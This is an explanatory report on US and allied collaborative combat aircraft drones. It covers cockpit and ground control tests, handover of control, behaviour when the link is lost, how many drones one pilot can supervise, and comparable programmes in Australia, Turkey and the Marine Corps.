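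### Orders from the cockpit

Fighter pilots began with the MQ-20 as a surrogate and moved on to a CCA about a year later, as the Air Force had planned. Autonomy Global's *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen* reported that officials intended to have an F-22 control a surrogate, using equipment close to what squadrons would receive, and then bring in real CCAs during 2026.

| Date | Aircraft | Where the fighter pilot was | Orders sent |
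|---|---|---|---|
| 21 October 2025 | F-22 and MQ-20 | In flight, Nevada | Orders for a mock mission; no detailed list |
| February 2026 | F-22 and MQ-20 | In flight, California | Manoeuvres, waypoints, patrol, engagement of a threat |
| Announced 27 May 2026 | F-35 and MQ-20 | In a fighter on the ground | Manoeuvres, waypoints, passing on tracks |
| Summer 2026 | YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A with crewed fighters | In flight | None |
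| Early October 2026 | F-22 and one YFQ-44A | In flight, California | Manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks |

The companies paid for the October 2025 flight themselves. General Atomics' *GA-ASI Lockheed Martin and L3Harris Collaborate on Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming Flight Test* (2025) describes it as part of a series meant to show "the art of the possible". General Atomics presented the flight as its own, while Lockheed told TWZ that it had "led and orchestrated" the demonstration and supplied the pilot's interface. Lockheed Martin (2025) reported that the F-22 pilot sent "control directions" to the drone. The flight showed that the tablet, GRACE and the radios could work together in the air, but neither company's account explains how much the software did on its own.

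General Atomics gave more detail about the February flight at Edwards Air Force Base, in which the F-22 pilot used Bashi instead of Lockheed's interface. The same type of drone had now taken orders through two companies' displays in about four months. The company's president, David Alexander, praised the software's ability to use the drone's own sensors and "make independent decisions", but the company didn't specify which decisions. Its announcement also mentions a "live engagement", but it describes only aircraft exchanging messages and orders, not firing weapons.

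The F-35 test was more limited because only the drone was flying. The F-35 pilot sat in the cockpit on the ground and sent orders through satellites in low orbit. The Aviationist's *F-35 Lightning II Takes Control of MQ-20 Avenger During Autonomy Testing* (2026) noted that General Atomics had not disclosed the test's date.

The drone also passed the F-35 information about other aircraft. According to General Atomics' *GA-ASI and U.S. Air Force Demonstrate Advanced Manned-Unmanned Teaming* (2026), this information came from ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their own positions. An enemy fighter would not broadcast its position, so the test covered the drone's ability to share a track but not its ability to find an opponent.

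A satellite link is still useful because it can reach a drone beyond the horizon. Military Aerospace explained that a network of many low-orbit satellites makes a team less dependent on direct radio contact or older satellites. The test was good evidence for the link but weak evidence for teaming, since the pilot was not flying an aircraft while using the tablet.

General Atomics did not report how many orders the pilots sent in any of these three tests, how long the drone took to respond or how often a pilot had to repeat an order. The tests therefore show that the path can work, but not how reliably it works.

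CCAs flew alongside crewed fighters in the summer of 2026. The YFQ-44A flew with an F-35 in July, and General Atomics' drone flew with an F-35 and an F-15E. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the fighters did not control the drones. *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s* (Newdick, 2026) and *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* (Trevithick, 2026) describe real teaming tests as still to come. The flights let the crews and test teams practise keeping a drone and a piloted jet safely in the same airspace, which they had to do before adding orders from the cockpit.

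In early October, an F-22 pilot gave a single YFQ-44A "high-level tactical directives", according to an Air Force release quoted by D'Urso. The drone's software carried out the directives as "dynamic" manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

Citing Anduril's account, 曾 (2026) reports in *首次！座艙中直接下達指令 美F-22空中即時指揮YFQ-44A* that the F-22 and YFQ-44A took off from Edwards and met in the air. The F-22 pilot then sent the drone an updated mission plan over a tactical data link. The test wing at Edwards, the Experimental Operations Unit and a test squadron from Nellis Air Force Base were among the groups involved.

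This was the first flight in which an airborne fighter pilot directed a real CCA. It came about four months after the Air Force ordered the drones into production. The release does not describe the pilot's other duties on the flight, and directing one drone in a planned test is much easier than directing one in combat. The Air Force planned a harder trial for December 2026, when CCAs were due to join crewed aircraft in a large exercise called Emerald Flag.

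### The people on the ground

A CCA needs people on the ground to prepare it, load its mission and start its take-off. In the April 2026 exercise at Edwards, they also gave it orders in flight. Members of the Experimental Operations Unit, not engineers or test pilots, ran every sortie. TWZ's *YFQ-44 Fury Fighter Drone Wraps Contested Operations Test* reported how they did it with Menace-T, an Anduril ground system built around a rugged laptop:

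1. They loaded a mission plan onto the YFQ-44A.
2. They started its automatic taxi and take-off.
3. They gave it tasks while it was flying.
4. After landing, they collected its data and checked the aircraft.

The person at the laptop did not steer the drone, so their role was closer to an F-22 pilot's than to a Gray Eagle crew's. The exercise showed that ordinary airmen could operate a CCA with little equipment, but it took place at a major test base. The U.S. Air Force credited the wing at Edwards with, among other things, arranging radio frequencies to prevent interference. A small base near the fighting might have nobody to do that, and an enemy might be jamming the same frequencies.

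The U.S. Air Force is developing a portable Command and Control Enclave, a set of ground equipment that airmen could move quickly and use to command CCAs from a temporary base. The Air Force tested how easily people could move the prototypes and how adaptable their software was. Adaptability matters because the ground equipment has to keep up with every change to the drones' mission software.

An enemy can also attack an enclave, and may be able to locate it by its antennas' transmissions. Moving the enclave may interrupt contact with drones already in the air, but handing them to a fighter pilot before the move would avoid the interruption.

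### How control could change hands

An Apache crew has to ask the Gray Eagle's ground operator for control, and the operator can take it back at any time. The October 2026 flight must have had a similar arrangement, because the F-22 pilot sent an updated plan to a drone already in the air. The drone was therefore following an earlier plan, most likely from the ground team. 曾's account does not describe how the pilot gained the authority to change that plan.

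One option is to let only one person command the drone at a time. The ground team would offer control, the pilot would accept, and the drone would then ignore new tasks from the ground. This would prevent conflicting orders, but a lost message during the handover could leave each side believing the other is in charge. The drone should therefore keep obeying its old controller until it has confirmed the new one.

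Alternatively, the pilot and the ground team could both send orders under a fixed ranking. The pilot might control the patrol while the ground team can still recall the drone. This is more flexible, but their orders can conflict. If the ground team recalls a drone that is low on fuel just as the pilot sends it to block an enemy fighter, the software needs a rule for which order to follow, and the pilot needs to know immediately if the drone is leaving.

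### Is the fighter pilot really the lead?

Ground teams commanded the CCAs in the February software flight and the April exercise, and fighter pilots gave no orders in the summer formations. Based on these events, the fighter pilot seems more like a late addition to the team than its leader.

Ground teams directed the early flights partly because of the normal order of testing. Engineers checking whether new software can keep a drone inside its airspace gain nothing from having a fighter pilot give the orders, and a ground team can watch the drone without also flying a jet. The early flights are therefore weak evidence of who will lead in combat.

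The F-35 test raises a more serious doubt about whether a fighter pilot should direct the drone. The pilot sat in a parked jet and used a tablet to direct a distant drone by satellite. Someone in an office with the same tablet could presumably have done so too, and could have given the drone full attention. If the satellite link is reliable, the case for giving the job to a busy fighter pilot is weak.

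But the Air Force is preparing for a war in which China would try to break such links. A fighter flying near its drones may be able to reach them over a short radio link when a distant base cannot. Its pilot also sees the fight develop, knows what help the fighter needs, and can order it without waiting for someone else to understand the situation.

So far, the pilot is best described as leading for part of the flight. The ground team chooses the first plan and launches the drone, and the pilot can change its task once they meet. That fits the usual meaning of a crewed lead, but only the October flight has shown it with a CCA, and that flight used one drone.

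### When the link fails

A drone can lose contact with the fighter but stay in contact with the ground, or it can lose contact with everyone. If it loses only the fighter, the ground team could take over, provided the rules for changing control allow it. If it loses everyone, it has to follow instructions that people gave it beforehand. There are three basic possibilities for the drone on patrol 60 km ahead of the F-22.

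A drone that loses radio contact could return to base. This is the most predictable response, and it saves the aircraft if the fault is in its own radio. But it lets an enemy remove drones from the battle by jamming them, and several drones flying home without radio contact could endanger other aircraft and friendly air defences.

It could hold, circling in a safe place until the link comes back. This works well for short interruptions, such as when a turning fighter blocks its own antenna. A drone that holds for too long wastes fuel and becomes an easy target if the enemy learns the pattern. The limit is simple to calculate:

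longest hold = fuel remaining − fuel to get home − reserve

with each amount measured in minutes of flight. With 90 minutes of fuel, a 35-minute trip home and a 15-minute reserve, the drone could wait for 40 minutes before it had to leave.

It could also continue the task. This may affect a patrol very little, because the drone was already working out its own route. The danger is that the drone could follow an outdated order, because it won't receive the update if the F-22 pilot has called in friendly aircraft or moved the patrol area.

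The choice can change during a mission. A drone could finish its current circuit, hold for a fixed time and then return, or it could continue a search but break off an attack. People would have to set these rules before take-off or update them while the link still worked, and the pilot would need to know them to predict where a drone that had lost contact would be.

Earlier Air Force projects gave the software some freedom to decide what to do when it lost the link. In Have Raider II, the F-16 continued its mission when testers cut the link. Skyborg's designers wanted the software to choose a response that fitted the commander's objectives.

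Levin wrote that the YFQ-44A "returns to land at the push of a button", so the drone can already bring itself home when a person orders it to. This does not establish that it would do the same when nobody can reach it.

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* makes the broader promise that a human operator decides on every weapon release and "maintains command and control of the platform at all times". No operator can literally do that while every link is down. The promise makes most sense as a limit on what a cut-off drone may do, especially with its weapons. It does not settle whether a cut-off drone on patrol should go home, wait or keep searching.

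## How many drones one pilot can supervise

A pilot's attention limits how many drones the pilot can command, however good the radio link is. A drone can obey every order and still be out of the pilot's control if the pilot is too busy to see what it is doing. Suppose a drone is about to chase an enemy aircraft out of its patrol area, and the pilot has 15 seconds to call it back. If the pilot spends those seconds avoiding a missile, the drone's software decides whether to continue the chase.

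Military aircrew in simulators have managed three drones with good results. Officials and companies have suggested as many as eight per fighter, but they have published little evidence that a pilot in combat could supervise that many.

### Two people in an Apache, one in a fighter

Even one drone takes up much of an Apache gunner's attention. In *AH-64D Apache Longbow Aircrew Workload Assessment for Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Employment* (Durbin and Hicks, 2009), ten Apache pilots flew simulated escort missions in two-person crews. The gunner could take control of a drone's camera and flight path, and an operator at a separate desk flew it the rest of the time.

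The crews rated their workload on a ten-point scale of how much spare capacity they had left. Gunners averaged 2.6 and the pilots flying the helicopter 2.9, well below the Army's limit of 6. Gunners rated these missions as slightly easier than similar ones without a drone, because the drone's view helped them find targets sooner and from farther away. But experienced Apache pilots who watched the missions rated the gunners' workload at 4.9 and the pilots' at 4.3. Durbin and Hicks suggested that observers notice mistakes the crews miss. If so, pilots may be poor judges of when they have too much to do.

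Eye tracking showed that gunners spent 49 percent of the time looking at the drone's video and only 6 percent looking outside. They sometimes missed radio calls or let the helicopter's own sight drift. Some asked for control of the drone's flight path but were then too busy to take it. The crews could cope because the other pilot spent about three-quarters of the time looking outside and flying the helicopter.

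The pilot of a single-seat F-22 or F-35 has nobody to share the work with, and can't watch drone video for half the mission.

### The fan-out estimate

Researchers who study how people work with robots call the number of robots one person can handle "fan-out". *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, a 2023 paper on robot swarms, gives a formula that Olsen and Goodrich proposed in 2003:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

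Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long a person needs to attend to it. If a drone can patrol for 100 seconds unattended and then needs 20 seconds of the pilot's time, the fan-out, or number of drones the pilot can supervise, is 100 / 20 + 1 = 6. The pilot can attend to five other drones while the first works alone, and the "+ 1" counts the first drone.

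That result holds only if the pilot has nothing else to do. If flying the fighter takes half the pilot's attention, only 60 seconds of each 120-second cycle remain for the drones, which is enough for three.

The fan-out formula also assumes that the drones need help one at a time. If two need it at once, one has to wait. A simple correction is to add the average wait to the interaction time. With a 20-second wait, the fan-out falls to 100 / (20 + 20) + 1 = 3.5, so the pilot can supervise three drones.

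Combat shortens neglect time, because a plan goes out of date sooner when the enemy is manoeuvring. The table shows the effect with invented but plausible times.

| Situation | Neglect time | Interaction time | Average wait | Attention left for drones | Drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet patrol | 100 s | 20 s | None | All | 6 |
| Quiet patrol, pilot also flying | 100 s | 20 s | None | Half | 3 |
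| Quiet patrol, drones sometimes waiting | 100 s | 20 s | 20 s | All | 3 |
| Combat | 20 s | 20 s | None | All | 2 |
| Combat, pilot also flying | 20 s | 20 s | None | Half | 1 |

An average over the whole flight would hide this drop, since a mission may include an hour of quiet flying and five minutes of fighting. A pilot who takes six drones into a fight but can supervise only one has to rely on software to control the other five.

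Measured values vary with the task. In a search-and-rescue experiment, *Plan or not* (2014) found a fan-out of 1.66 for a robot that could not plan for itself and 2.30 for one that could. By the formula, the first robot took up about 60 percent of a person's time and the second about 43 percent. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) describes an earlier study, of users who had no aircraft of their own to fly, in which the benefit of adding simulated search robots levelled off at about eight.

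The formula also assumes all the robots are alike. The Air Force's two types of CCA may behave differently, especially if they run different software. The Air Force Research Laboratory has run an experiment on how similarity among drones affects pilots' decisions, but Myers (2025), in *Fights On*, described it before the results were out.

### Delegation by plays

A pilot can increase neglect time by putting more work into each order. A play, as in football, is a plan that people and software share beforehand. The pilot calls the play and fills in a few details, such as the area to search, and the software gives each drone its part. Miller argues in *Delegation Architectures* that such delegation has to replace detailed control as fewer people command more drones.

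In *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005), people led up to eight simulated robots in games of capture the flag, using preset plays, waypoints for individual robots, or both. A flexible interface offering both improved the team's performance. Flexibility helps because a play suits only the situations its designers expected, and a person can use waypoints for the rest.

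The Army tried task-level delegation with helicopter crews in a project called SCORCH, which Army psychologist Grant Taylor helped run. For *Removing the bottleneck* (Alicia, Taylor and colleagues, 2018), 16 Army aviators flew in a simulator with touchscreens and software that helped them recognise targets. One crew member could manage at least three drones during complex missions, although delegation made only some tasks more efficient. *Unmanned aerial system improves situational awareness and mission performance* (Ficken, 2017) reports that the aviators performed better without a higher workload. One said that in quieter moments, "I could think ahead to the next phases of the mission."

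These results are good evidence that a gunner or mission commander can supervise three drones while someone else flies the helicopter, but weaker evidence of how many a fighter pilot can supervise while flying alone.

### Fighter pilots with three drones

Heilemann, Lindner and Schulte (2021), in *Experimental evaluation of tasking and teaming design patterns for human delegation*, tested eight German Air Force aircrew in a fast-jet simulator. Each commanded three armed drones that had to find a target, attack it and check the damage while new missile sites appeared. They either fitted each task into the plan by hand or had a planning program do it.

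The program saved less than a second on a typical order, but much more when one task depended on another. Giving the whole team a single order was 9.5 seconds faster than giving each drone its own task, and the aircrew chose team orders in 81 percent of the situations that called for teamwork. They corrected planning mistakes in about 20 seconds with the program and about 180 seconds without it, but they made only five mistakes in all, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

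In a second experiment, each participant flew six full missions with various mixes of drones. Some mixes included a swarm, which the participant commanded as if it were one aircraft. Nobody reported feeling overwhelmed, but Heilemann and colleagues concluded that giving orders might take too long in urgent situations, when a pilot most needs to change what a drone is doing.

In an American study, nine former military pilots flew a simulated fighter with three drones against four enemy aircraft, and had ten minutes to win before a friendly bomber arrived. Andrews, Rusnock and colleagues (2020), in *Reshaping Airpower*, used video of those fights to build a computer model of the pilot's tasks. They then compared simulated fights with and without the drones.

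| Result in the model | With three drones | Without drones |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of enemy aircraft surviving | 1.58 | 3.78 |
| Fights in which all four enemies were destroyed | 18.4% | 0% |
| Average workload (overload begins at 60) | 42 | 34 |
| Peak workload in a typical fight | 61 | 47 |

On average, the pilot seemed to have capacity to spare, but workload reached the overload point when radio calls came in during an attack. Real pilots would probably drop a task at that point, as the Apache gunners did when they missed radio calls. The comparison of combat results is less informative, because the pilot without drones fought four enemies alone. A fairer test would give that pilot three human wingmen.

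### Keeping track of more than three

The evidence on larger numbers of drones is weaker. Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, asked five military helicopter pilots to give tasks to up to seven simulated drones. At intervals they told each pilot to look at a particular drone on the map and measured how long the pilot's eyes took to find it.

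The median was 0.48 seconds with two drones, 0.80 seconds with three and 0.54 seconds with four. The researchers had expected pilots to keep track of five to seven drones, but concluded that awareness got worse beyond two. The study is weak evidence for a limit of two, because the median with four drones was almost as good as with two, none of the differences was statistically significant, and the pilots weren't also flying the helicopter.

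In *Multimodal control of sensors on multiple simulated unmanned vehicles*, novices handled one, two, three or five simulated vehicles. Their workload rose most between one vehicle and three. Those using a gamepad also tended to issue fewer commands as the number of vehicles grew, so each vehicle got less direction.

### The ratios the Air Force has stated

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’* reported in January 2025 that the Air Force was considering more drones per fighter than before. Air Combat Command's *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms* reports that the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two XQ-58A drones in flight during testing. AVweb's *Five Aircraft, One Pilot* describes a British trial in which a Tornado pilot commanded four drones, although three were simulated and an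 aircraft stood in for the fourth.

| Drones per crewed aircraft | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1 | Flown with a CCA: F-22 and YFQ-44A, October 2026 |
| 2 | Flown with XQ-58As: Air Combat Command |
| 3 | Simulator experiments with American and German aircrew |
| 4 | Partly simulated British trial: AVweb |
| 2 to 5 | Air Force leaders' suggestions from 2022, with 2 the usual planning figure |
| 6 or 7 | Mitchell Institute recommendation, 2022 |
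| 8 | Lockheed Martin's statement about what an F-35 can control |
| Secret | The Air Force's own estimate as of January 2025 |

Maj. Gen. Joseph Kunkel, the Air Force's director of force design, said in January 2025 that the workable ratio was "bigger than we thought". He credited "simple autonomy, simple algorithms" with reducing pilots' workload enough for them to use the drones effectively. The Air Force's tests may support this, but the ratio is classified, so outsiders can't check it. Lockheed claims its system can control eight drones, which may be more than a pilot can follow.

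Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, the acquisition officer, was less confident in December 2026, saying that "we risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected" (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). Both officers could be right, because simple software can reduce the number of orders a pilot gives while every extra drone still adds reports and sensor data.

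### Trusting the software too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what software shows or suggests without checking it. A pilot may act on a wrong recommendation or miss a problem because the software raised no alarm. The opposite error is disuse, in which a pilot who distrusts the software ignores good advice or keeps interrupting drones that are working well.

Misjudging how far to trust the drones distorts the fan-out estimate. A pilot who trusts them too much spends little time on each and seems able to handle more of them, at least until one goes wrong, while a pilot who trusts them too little wastes time on drones that need no help.

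The German aircrew trusted their drones and kept monitoring to a minimum. This was reasonable because no drone failed, but the experiment therefore could not show whether the crew would have noticed a failure. Heilemann and colleagues recommended adding failures to later studies.

In their results, the planning program assigned 105 tasks through team orders, and the aircrew moved only nine, all of which the program had given to the participant's own fighter. The program may have divided the other work well, or the aircrew may have checked only the tasks that affected them.

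The same paper describes stronger evidence of over-reliance from earlier fast-jet simulations. The researchers found that letting drones divide a whole mission among themselves reduced pilots' awareness and control and made them complacent.

Col. Timothy Helfrich said pilots were distrustful at first and wanted as much data and detailed control as possible, but asked for less as they gained confidence, according to Autonomy Global. This is an official's impression, and the change could reflect either well-founded trust or growing complacency. The University of Iowa's trust experiments, connected with the X-62A work, had not yet produced a way to distinguish the two.

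Testers could make some drones misreport a target's position and measure how long pilots took to notice. They could also count how often pilots interrupted drones that were working correctly. Pilots who trusted the drones the right amount would do well on both measures.

### Does more autonomy mean less work?

Autonomy often lets one pilot supervise more drones on routine tasks. The robot that could plan for itself took up less of a person's time, and the Army aviators managed three drones without a higher workload. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) traces the theory that pilots do worse with more drones to work on ground robots in the early 2010s, not on highly autonomous aircraft. The objection is a good one for transit flights and quiet patrols, but the paper's own research concerns delivery drones, which nobody is trying to deceive or shoot down.

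A U.S. Air Force review of about four decades of research found that automation can make people less aware of what is happening, add mental work because the system is more complicated, and slow their decisions.

The workload model of the fight against four enemies illustrates why. Andrews and colleagues scored the workload of giving a detailed order, such as "turn left", at 7.3 and that of giving a broad one, such as "attack target", at 6.6. Supervising the drone afterwards scored 11.8 for the detailed order and 10.8 for the broad one. These scores are inputs to the model, not measurements. They imply that watching a drone is harder than giving it an order, and that a broad order makes watching only slightly easier. Broad orders reduce workload mainly because the pilot gives fewer of them.

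More autonomy can also make a drone's unexpected actions harder to understand. If a drone turns without being told to, the pilot has to work out whether it is avoiding a threat, has a fault or has interpreted the task wrongly. Suppose better software doubles the neglect time in the first example to 200 seconds, but the pilot now needs 40 seconds to understand each drone. The fan-out is 200 / 40 + 1 = 6, the same as before.

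### Ways to reduce the load

The remedy with the best evidence is a second crew member. In a two-seat fighter such as the F-15E, the person in the back could direct the drones while the pilot flies. Authority would stay in the aircraft, but the two would have to agree on what the drones should do. In the Apache study, 80 percent of the pilots flying the helicopter said working with a drone required more coordination with the gunner. This remedy would not work in the single-seat F-22.

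A controller in another aircraft could give the drones full attention. The fighter pilot would have less to do, but would have to ask the controller to move a drone and wait for the answer. In a test by Lockheed Martin and the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory (2024), a "battle manager" aboard an L-39 jet used a touchscreen to assign targets to two L-29s flown by artificial intelligence. The L-29s worked together to defeat two mock enemy jets with simulated weapons. Australia has tried control from a larger aircraft.

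Ground supervisors could control the drones for part of the mission, so the pilot might command them only near the fight. Air Data News' *US Air Force tests how small teams will operate* describes an exercise at Creech Air Force Base in which people at several locations gave a YFQ-44A tasks at different stages of its missions. Ground supervision would help most during launch, transit and return, when the pilot is least busy. The pilot needs more help in combat, but an enemy may be jamming the link to the ground then.

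Levulis, DeLucia and Kim (2018), in *Effects of Touch, Voice, and Multimodal Input, and Task Load*, compared voice and touch control for people acting as a Black Hawk mission commander with three drones. The participants sorted the drones' photographs, watched for warnings and answered the radio. With voice alone they did worse on every task, and reported a higher workload, than with touch or a combination of the two. Voice orders compete with radio calls, which also caused the overload in the fighter model. Voice control would still free the pilot's hands and leave the pilot's authority unchanged, so it might benefit a fighter pilot with both hands on the controls more than a commander sitting at a screen.

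A pilot could lead more drones by assigning a larger task with each order, but would then decide less of what each drone does. A pilot who orders four drones to clear an area of enemy aircraft may not choose which drone takes which target. The pilot can keep some of that authority by requiring the drones to request approval before certain actions, but each request takes attention. If all four request approval at once and the pilot needs ten seconds to judge each request, the last drone waits 30 seconds before the pilot looks at its request. In a fight, that delay gives the pilot a strong reason to approve requests without studying them.

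## Drone wingmen in other services and countries

The US Air Force wants a fighter pilot to direct its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) as a "quarterback". *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports one such flight. Australia has instead directed its drone from a radar aircraft, and the US Navy is asking for a drone that can do much of its work without supervision from a crewed aircraft. Turkey's drone has shot down a target, apparently while controlled by people on the ground.

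| Drone | Who gave it tasks in flight | Who authorised a shot | Main public flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQ-28, Australia | Operator aboard an E-7A radar aircraft | The E-7A | Destroyed a jet target, December 2025 |
| Kizilelma, Turkey | Probably a ground crew | Unknown | Destroyed a jet target, November 2025 |
| Valkyrie, US Marine Corps | Company ground station, then a Marine | No missile shot announced | Electronic warfare test with crewed jets, April 2026 |
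| Carrier CCA, US Navy | No aircraft yet | No aircraft yet | None |
| GJ-11, China | Unknown | Unknown | Formation with crewed jets, shown in a 2025 video |
| S-70, Russia | Unknown | Unknown | Flight with a Su-57, 2019 |

### Australia's radar aircraft in charge

The MQ-28 Ghost Bat is a jet drone that Boeing developed in Australia. An operator can control it from an E-7A Wedgetail, an airliner-sized aircraft with a large radar on its back and a cabin of operators at consoles. In June 2025, a single operator aboard an E-7A controlled two MQ-28s in flight and a third, simulated one on a mission against an airborne target. Boeing (2025) described the drones' role as flying ahead of crewed aircraft to protect them. The operator did not have to fly the E-7A, so the test is a poor guide to how many drones a fighter pilot could handle.

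On 8 December 2025 an MQ-28 destroyed a Phoenix, a jet-powered target drone, over the Woomera range in South Australia. Boeing (2025) gives this sequence:

1. The MQ-28, an E-7A and an F/A-18F Super Hornet fighter take off from separate places.
2. An operator aboard the E-7A takes custody of the MQ-28, with responsibility for its safety and for overseeing the engagement.
3. The Super Hornet joins the MQ-28 in combat formation, then identifies and tracks the target. All three aircraft share the targeting data.
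4. The MQ-28 adjusts its position.
5. The E-7A authorises the engagement, and the MQ-28 fires an AIM-120 missile.

The E-7A's crew kept authority over the drone and the shot, so the Australian Department of Defence (2025) called the MQ-28 a loyal wingman to the E-7A. The Super Hornet could be mistaken for the lead because it flew in formation with the drone, but its crew only supplied targeting data.

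Boeing called the shot an "autonomous weapon engagement", although a person approved it. "Autonomous" presumably refers to the flying and the weapon steps. Boeing doesn't say whether software or the operator chose the drone's new position before the shot, so it is hard to tell how much of the attack the software planned.

The drone also relied on the fighter to find the target. TWZ's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Has Fired An AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* noted that photographs from the trial showed no infrared search sensor on the MQ-28, though some MQ-28s have carried one. The shot is good evidence that three aircraft can share a target and divide the work, but not that an MQ-28 can find an enemy by itself.

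An operator at a console aboard an E-7A sees a much larger radar picture than a fighter pilot does. But the E-7A is big, and its radar transmissions reveal its position. An enemy with long-range missiles could force it to stay back, which would lengthen its link to the drone and make the link easier to jam. Australia also has only six E-7As.

Australia may not control the drone from the E-7A on every mission. After the shot, Defence Industry Minister Pat Conroy said the drone turned "a single fighter jet into a formidable team". The Super Hornet has two seats, so the crew member in the back could direct a drone if the E-7A were out of reach.

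The government ordered six more MQ-28s of an improved version and a prototype of the next version. In June 2026 the drone went to Valiant Shield, a large military exercise in the Pacific, to refine tactics, as D'Urso (2026) reported in *MQ-28 Ghost Bat to Take Part in Exercise Valiant Shield 2026*. In *Boeing’s MQ-28 Ghost Bat makes Farnborough Airshow debut*, Sampson (2026) called it the first CCA to join a multinational operational exercise of this kind.

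### Turkey's drone with its own radar

Nine days before the Australian shot, a Turkish Kizilelma destroyed a jet-powered target off the Black Sea coast near Sinop. Its maker, Baykar, calls it an unmanned fighter and not a wingman. Yaylali reported in *Kizilelma UCAV demonstrates BVR combat capability with Gökdogan missile* that the fifth prototype flew the test and that a Murad radar detected the target. The drone then fired a Gökdoğan, a radar-guided missile that can hit aircraft beyond visual range. According to TWZ's *Turkey’s Fighter-Like Kizilelma Drone Shot Down Aerial Target With Radar-Guided Missile*, the missile climbed after launch to extend its range and hit the target almost head-on.

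Baykar's *A NEW CHAPTER IN AVIATION HISTORY!* (2025) claims the first such kill by an unmanned fighter. The Kizilelma used its own radar, the Murad, for the targeting that the Super Hornet did for the MQ-28. Both drones hit real aircraft, while the American YFQ-44A fired its missile in July 2026 at what the U.S. Air Force called a digital target.

It is less clear who controlled the Kizilelma. Crews in ground stations control Baykar's other drones, and most likely controlled this one too. Turkish F-16s took part in the test programme, but no public account identifies an F-16 pilot as the drone's controller. Baykar's *HISTORIC TRIAL FOR BAYRAKTAR KIZILELMA* (2025) describes a test ten days earlier in which two F-16s flew with the drone and one of them was the target for a simulated missile.

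The Turkish air force commander, Gen. Ziya Cemal Kadıoğlu, announced that an uncrewed aircraft had "fired an air-to-air missile with radar guidance". His wording makes clear which aircraft carried the missile, but not who approved the shot. The test therefore provides stronger evidence than the Australian one of what a drone's own sensor can do, but almost none about teaming.

Turkey also plans to fly the Kizilelma from the assault ship *Anadolu* and from an aircraft carrier now under construction, according to Naval News' *Unmanned Fighter Jet Bayraktar KIZILELMA Hits Target in First Air-to-Air Test-Firing* (2025). The Turkish navy has no crewed jets that can fly from ships, so the drone's controllers will have to work from the ship or a ground station unless fighters from land bases can reach the area.

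### The Marine Corps and the Valkyrie

Like the Air Force, the Marine Corps wants the F-35 to lead its drones. Col. Thomas Bolen, who heads the Corps' tactical aviation branch, said, "We want the F-35 to be a quarterback" (Trevithick, 2026, *F-35s Quarterbacking Drones Seen As Gateway To USMC’s 6th Gen Fighter*). But the Marines chose a different drone and want it to do different work first.

The MQ-58 Valkyrie is a Marine version of the Kratos XQ-58 that Skyborg used. *MQ-58 Valkyrie Drones Now Cost $6M-$8M Each* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that a Valkyrie cost $6 million to $8 million in November 2026, without certain mission systems. The Air Force's limit of about $30 million per CCA would buy roughly four or five at that price, although this comparison understates the Valkyrie's full cost because it leaves out those systems. Navy Times' *US Marine Corps advances plans for drone wingman*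 (2026) reports that the Marines want the drone to take on some of the risk that F-35 pilots now face.

The Marines' drone will first be used for electronic warfare, such as jamming enemy radars. Someone still has to decide when it transmits, because jamming can disrupt friendly equipment and give away the drone's position. But an operator who makes a mistake can switch off a jammer much more easily than stop a missile in flight. The Marines can therefore gain experience directing a drone in combat before they have to decide who may fire its weapons.

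In April 2026 a Valkyrie flew over southern California with several F-35s and an F/A-18. According to Seapower Magazine's *USMC Valkyrie Demonstrates Beyond-Line-Of-Sight C2 in Flight at Test Range* (2026), a company announcement, the drone took off from a launcher rather than a runway, controlled from Kratos's ground station. A Marine then took over through an interface made by Autonodyne, which also made the tablet software used in one of the F-22 tests. The drone met its electronic warfare objectives and flew itself back to the recovery point.

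Kratos didn't disclose where the Marine was. The control link reached beyond the horizon, which suggests the Marine was far away rather than piloting one of the accompanying jets. If so, the flight tested the handover that a fighter-led team needs, but the fighter pilots still weren't leading the team.

The Marines have not decided how the F-35 will take on that role. Col. Scott Shadforth, who manages the drone's development, said there was "no set solution at the moment" for how CCAs would operate with the service's crewed aircraft. *First USMC MQ-58 Valkyrie CCA Drones To Arrive In 2029* (Newdick, 2026) reported that Shadforth hoped to deliver prototypes in summer 2029 to VMX-1, a Marine test squadron in Arizona, which would then work out the tactics. Operational testing would start the same year, according to DefenseScoop's *Marine Corps charts path for future aviation ops led by drones*.

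In January 2026 the U.S. Marine Corps set up a task force for the drone's introduction and assigned one of its five teams to connect the drone to command networks (*MAGTF UNMANNED EXPEDITIONARY*, 2026). The service is also using General Atomics' YFQ-42A as a surrogate to evaluate how such a drone works with crewed fighters, according to Seapower Magazine's *U.S. Marine Corps Selects GA-ASI for MUX TACAIR Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* (2026).

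The F-35's upgrade schedule may delay teaming. Marine leaders consider the jet's Block 4 upgrade important for working with drones, but Lt. Gen. William Swan, the head of Marine aviation, expected it to take about ten years to reach the whole fleet. The first Valkyries could therefore arrive while many of the jets meant to lead them still lack the upgrade.

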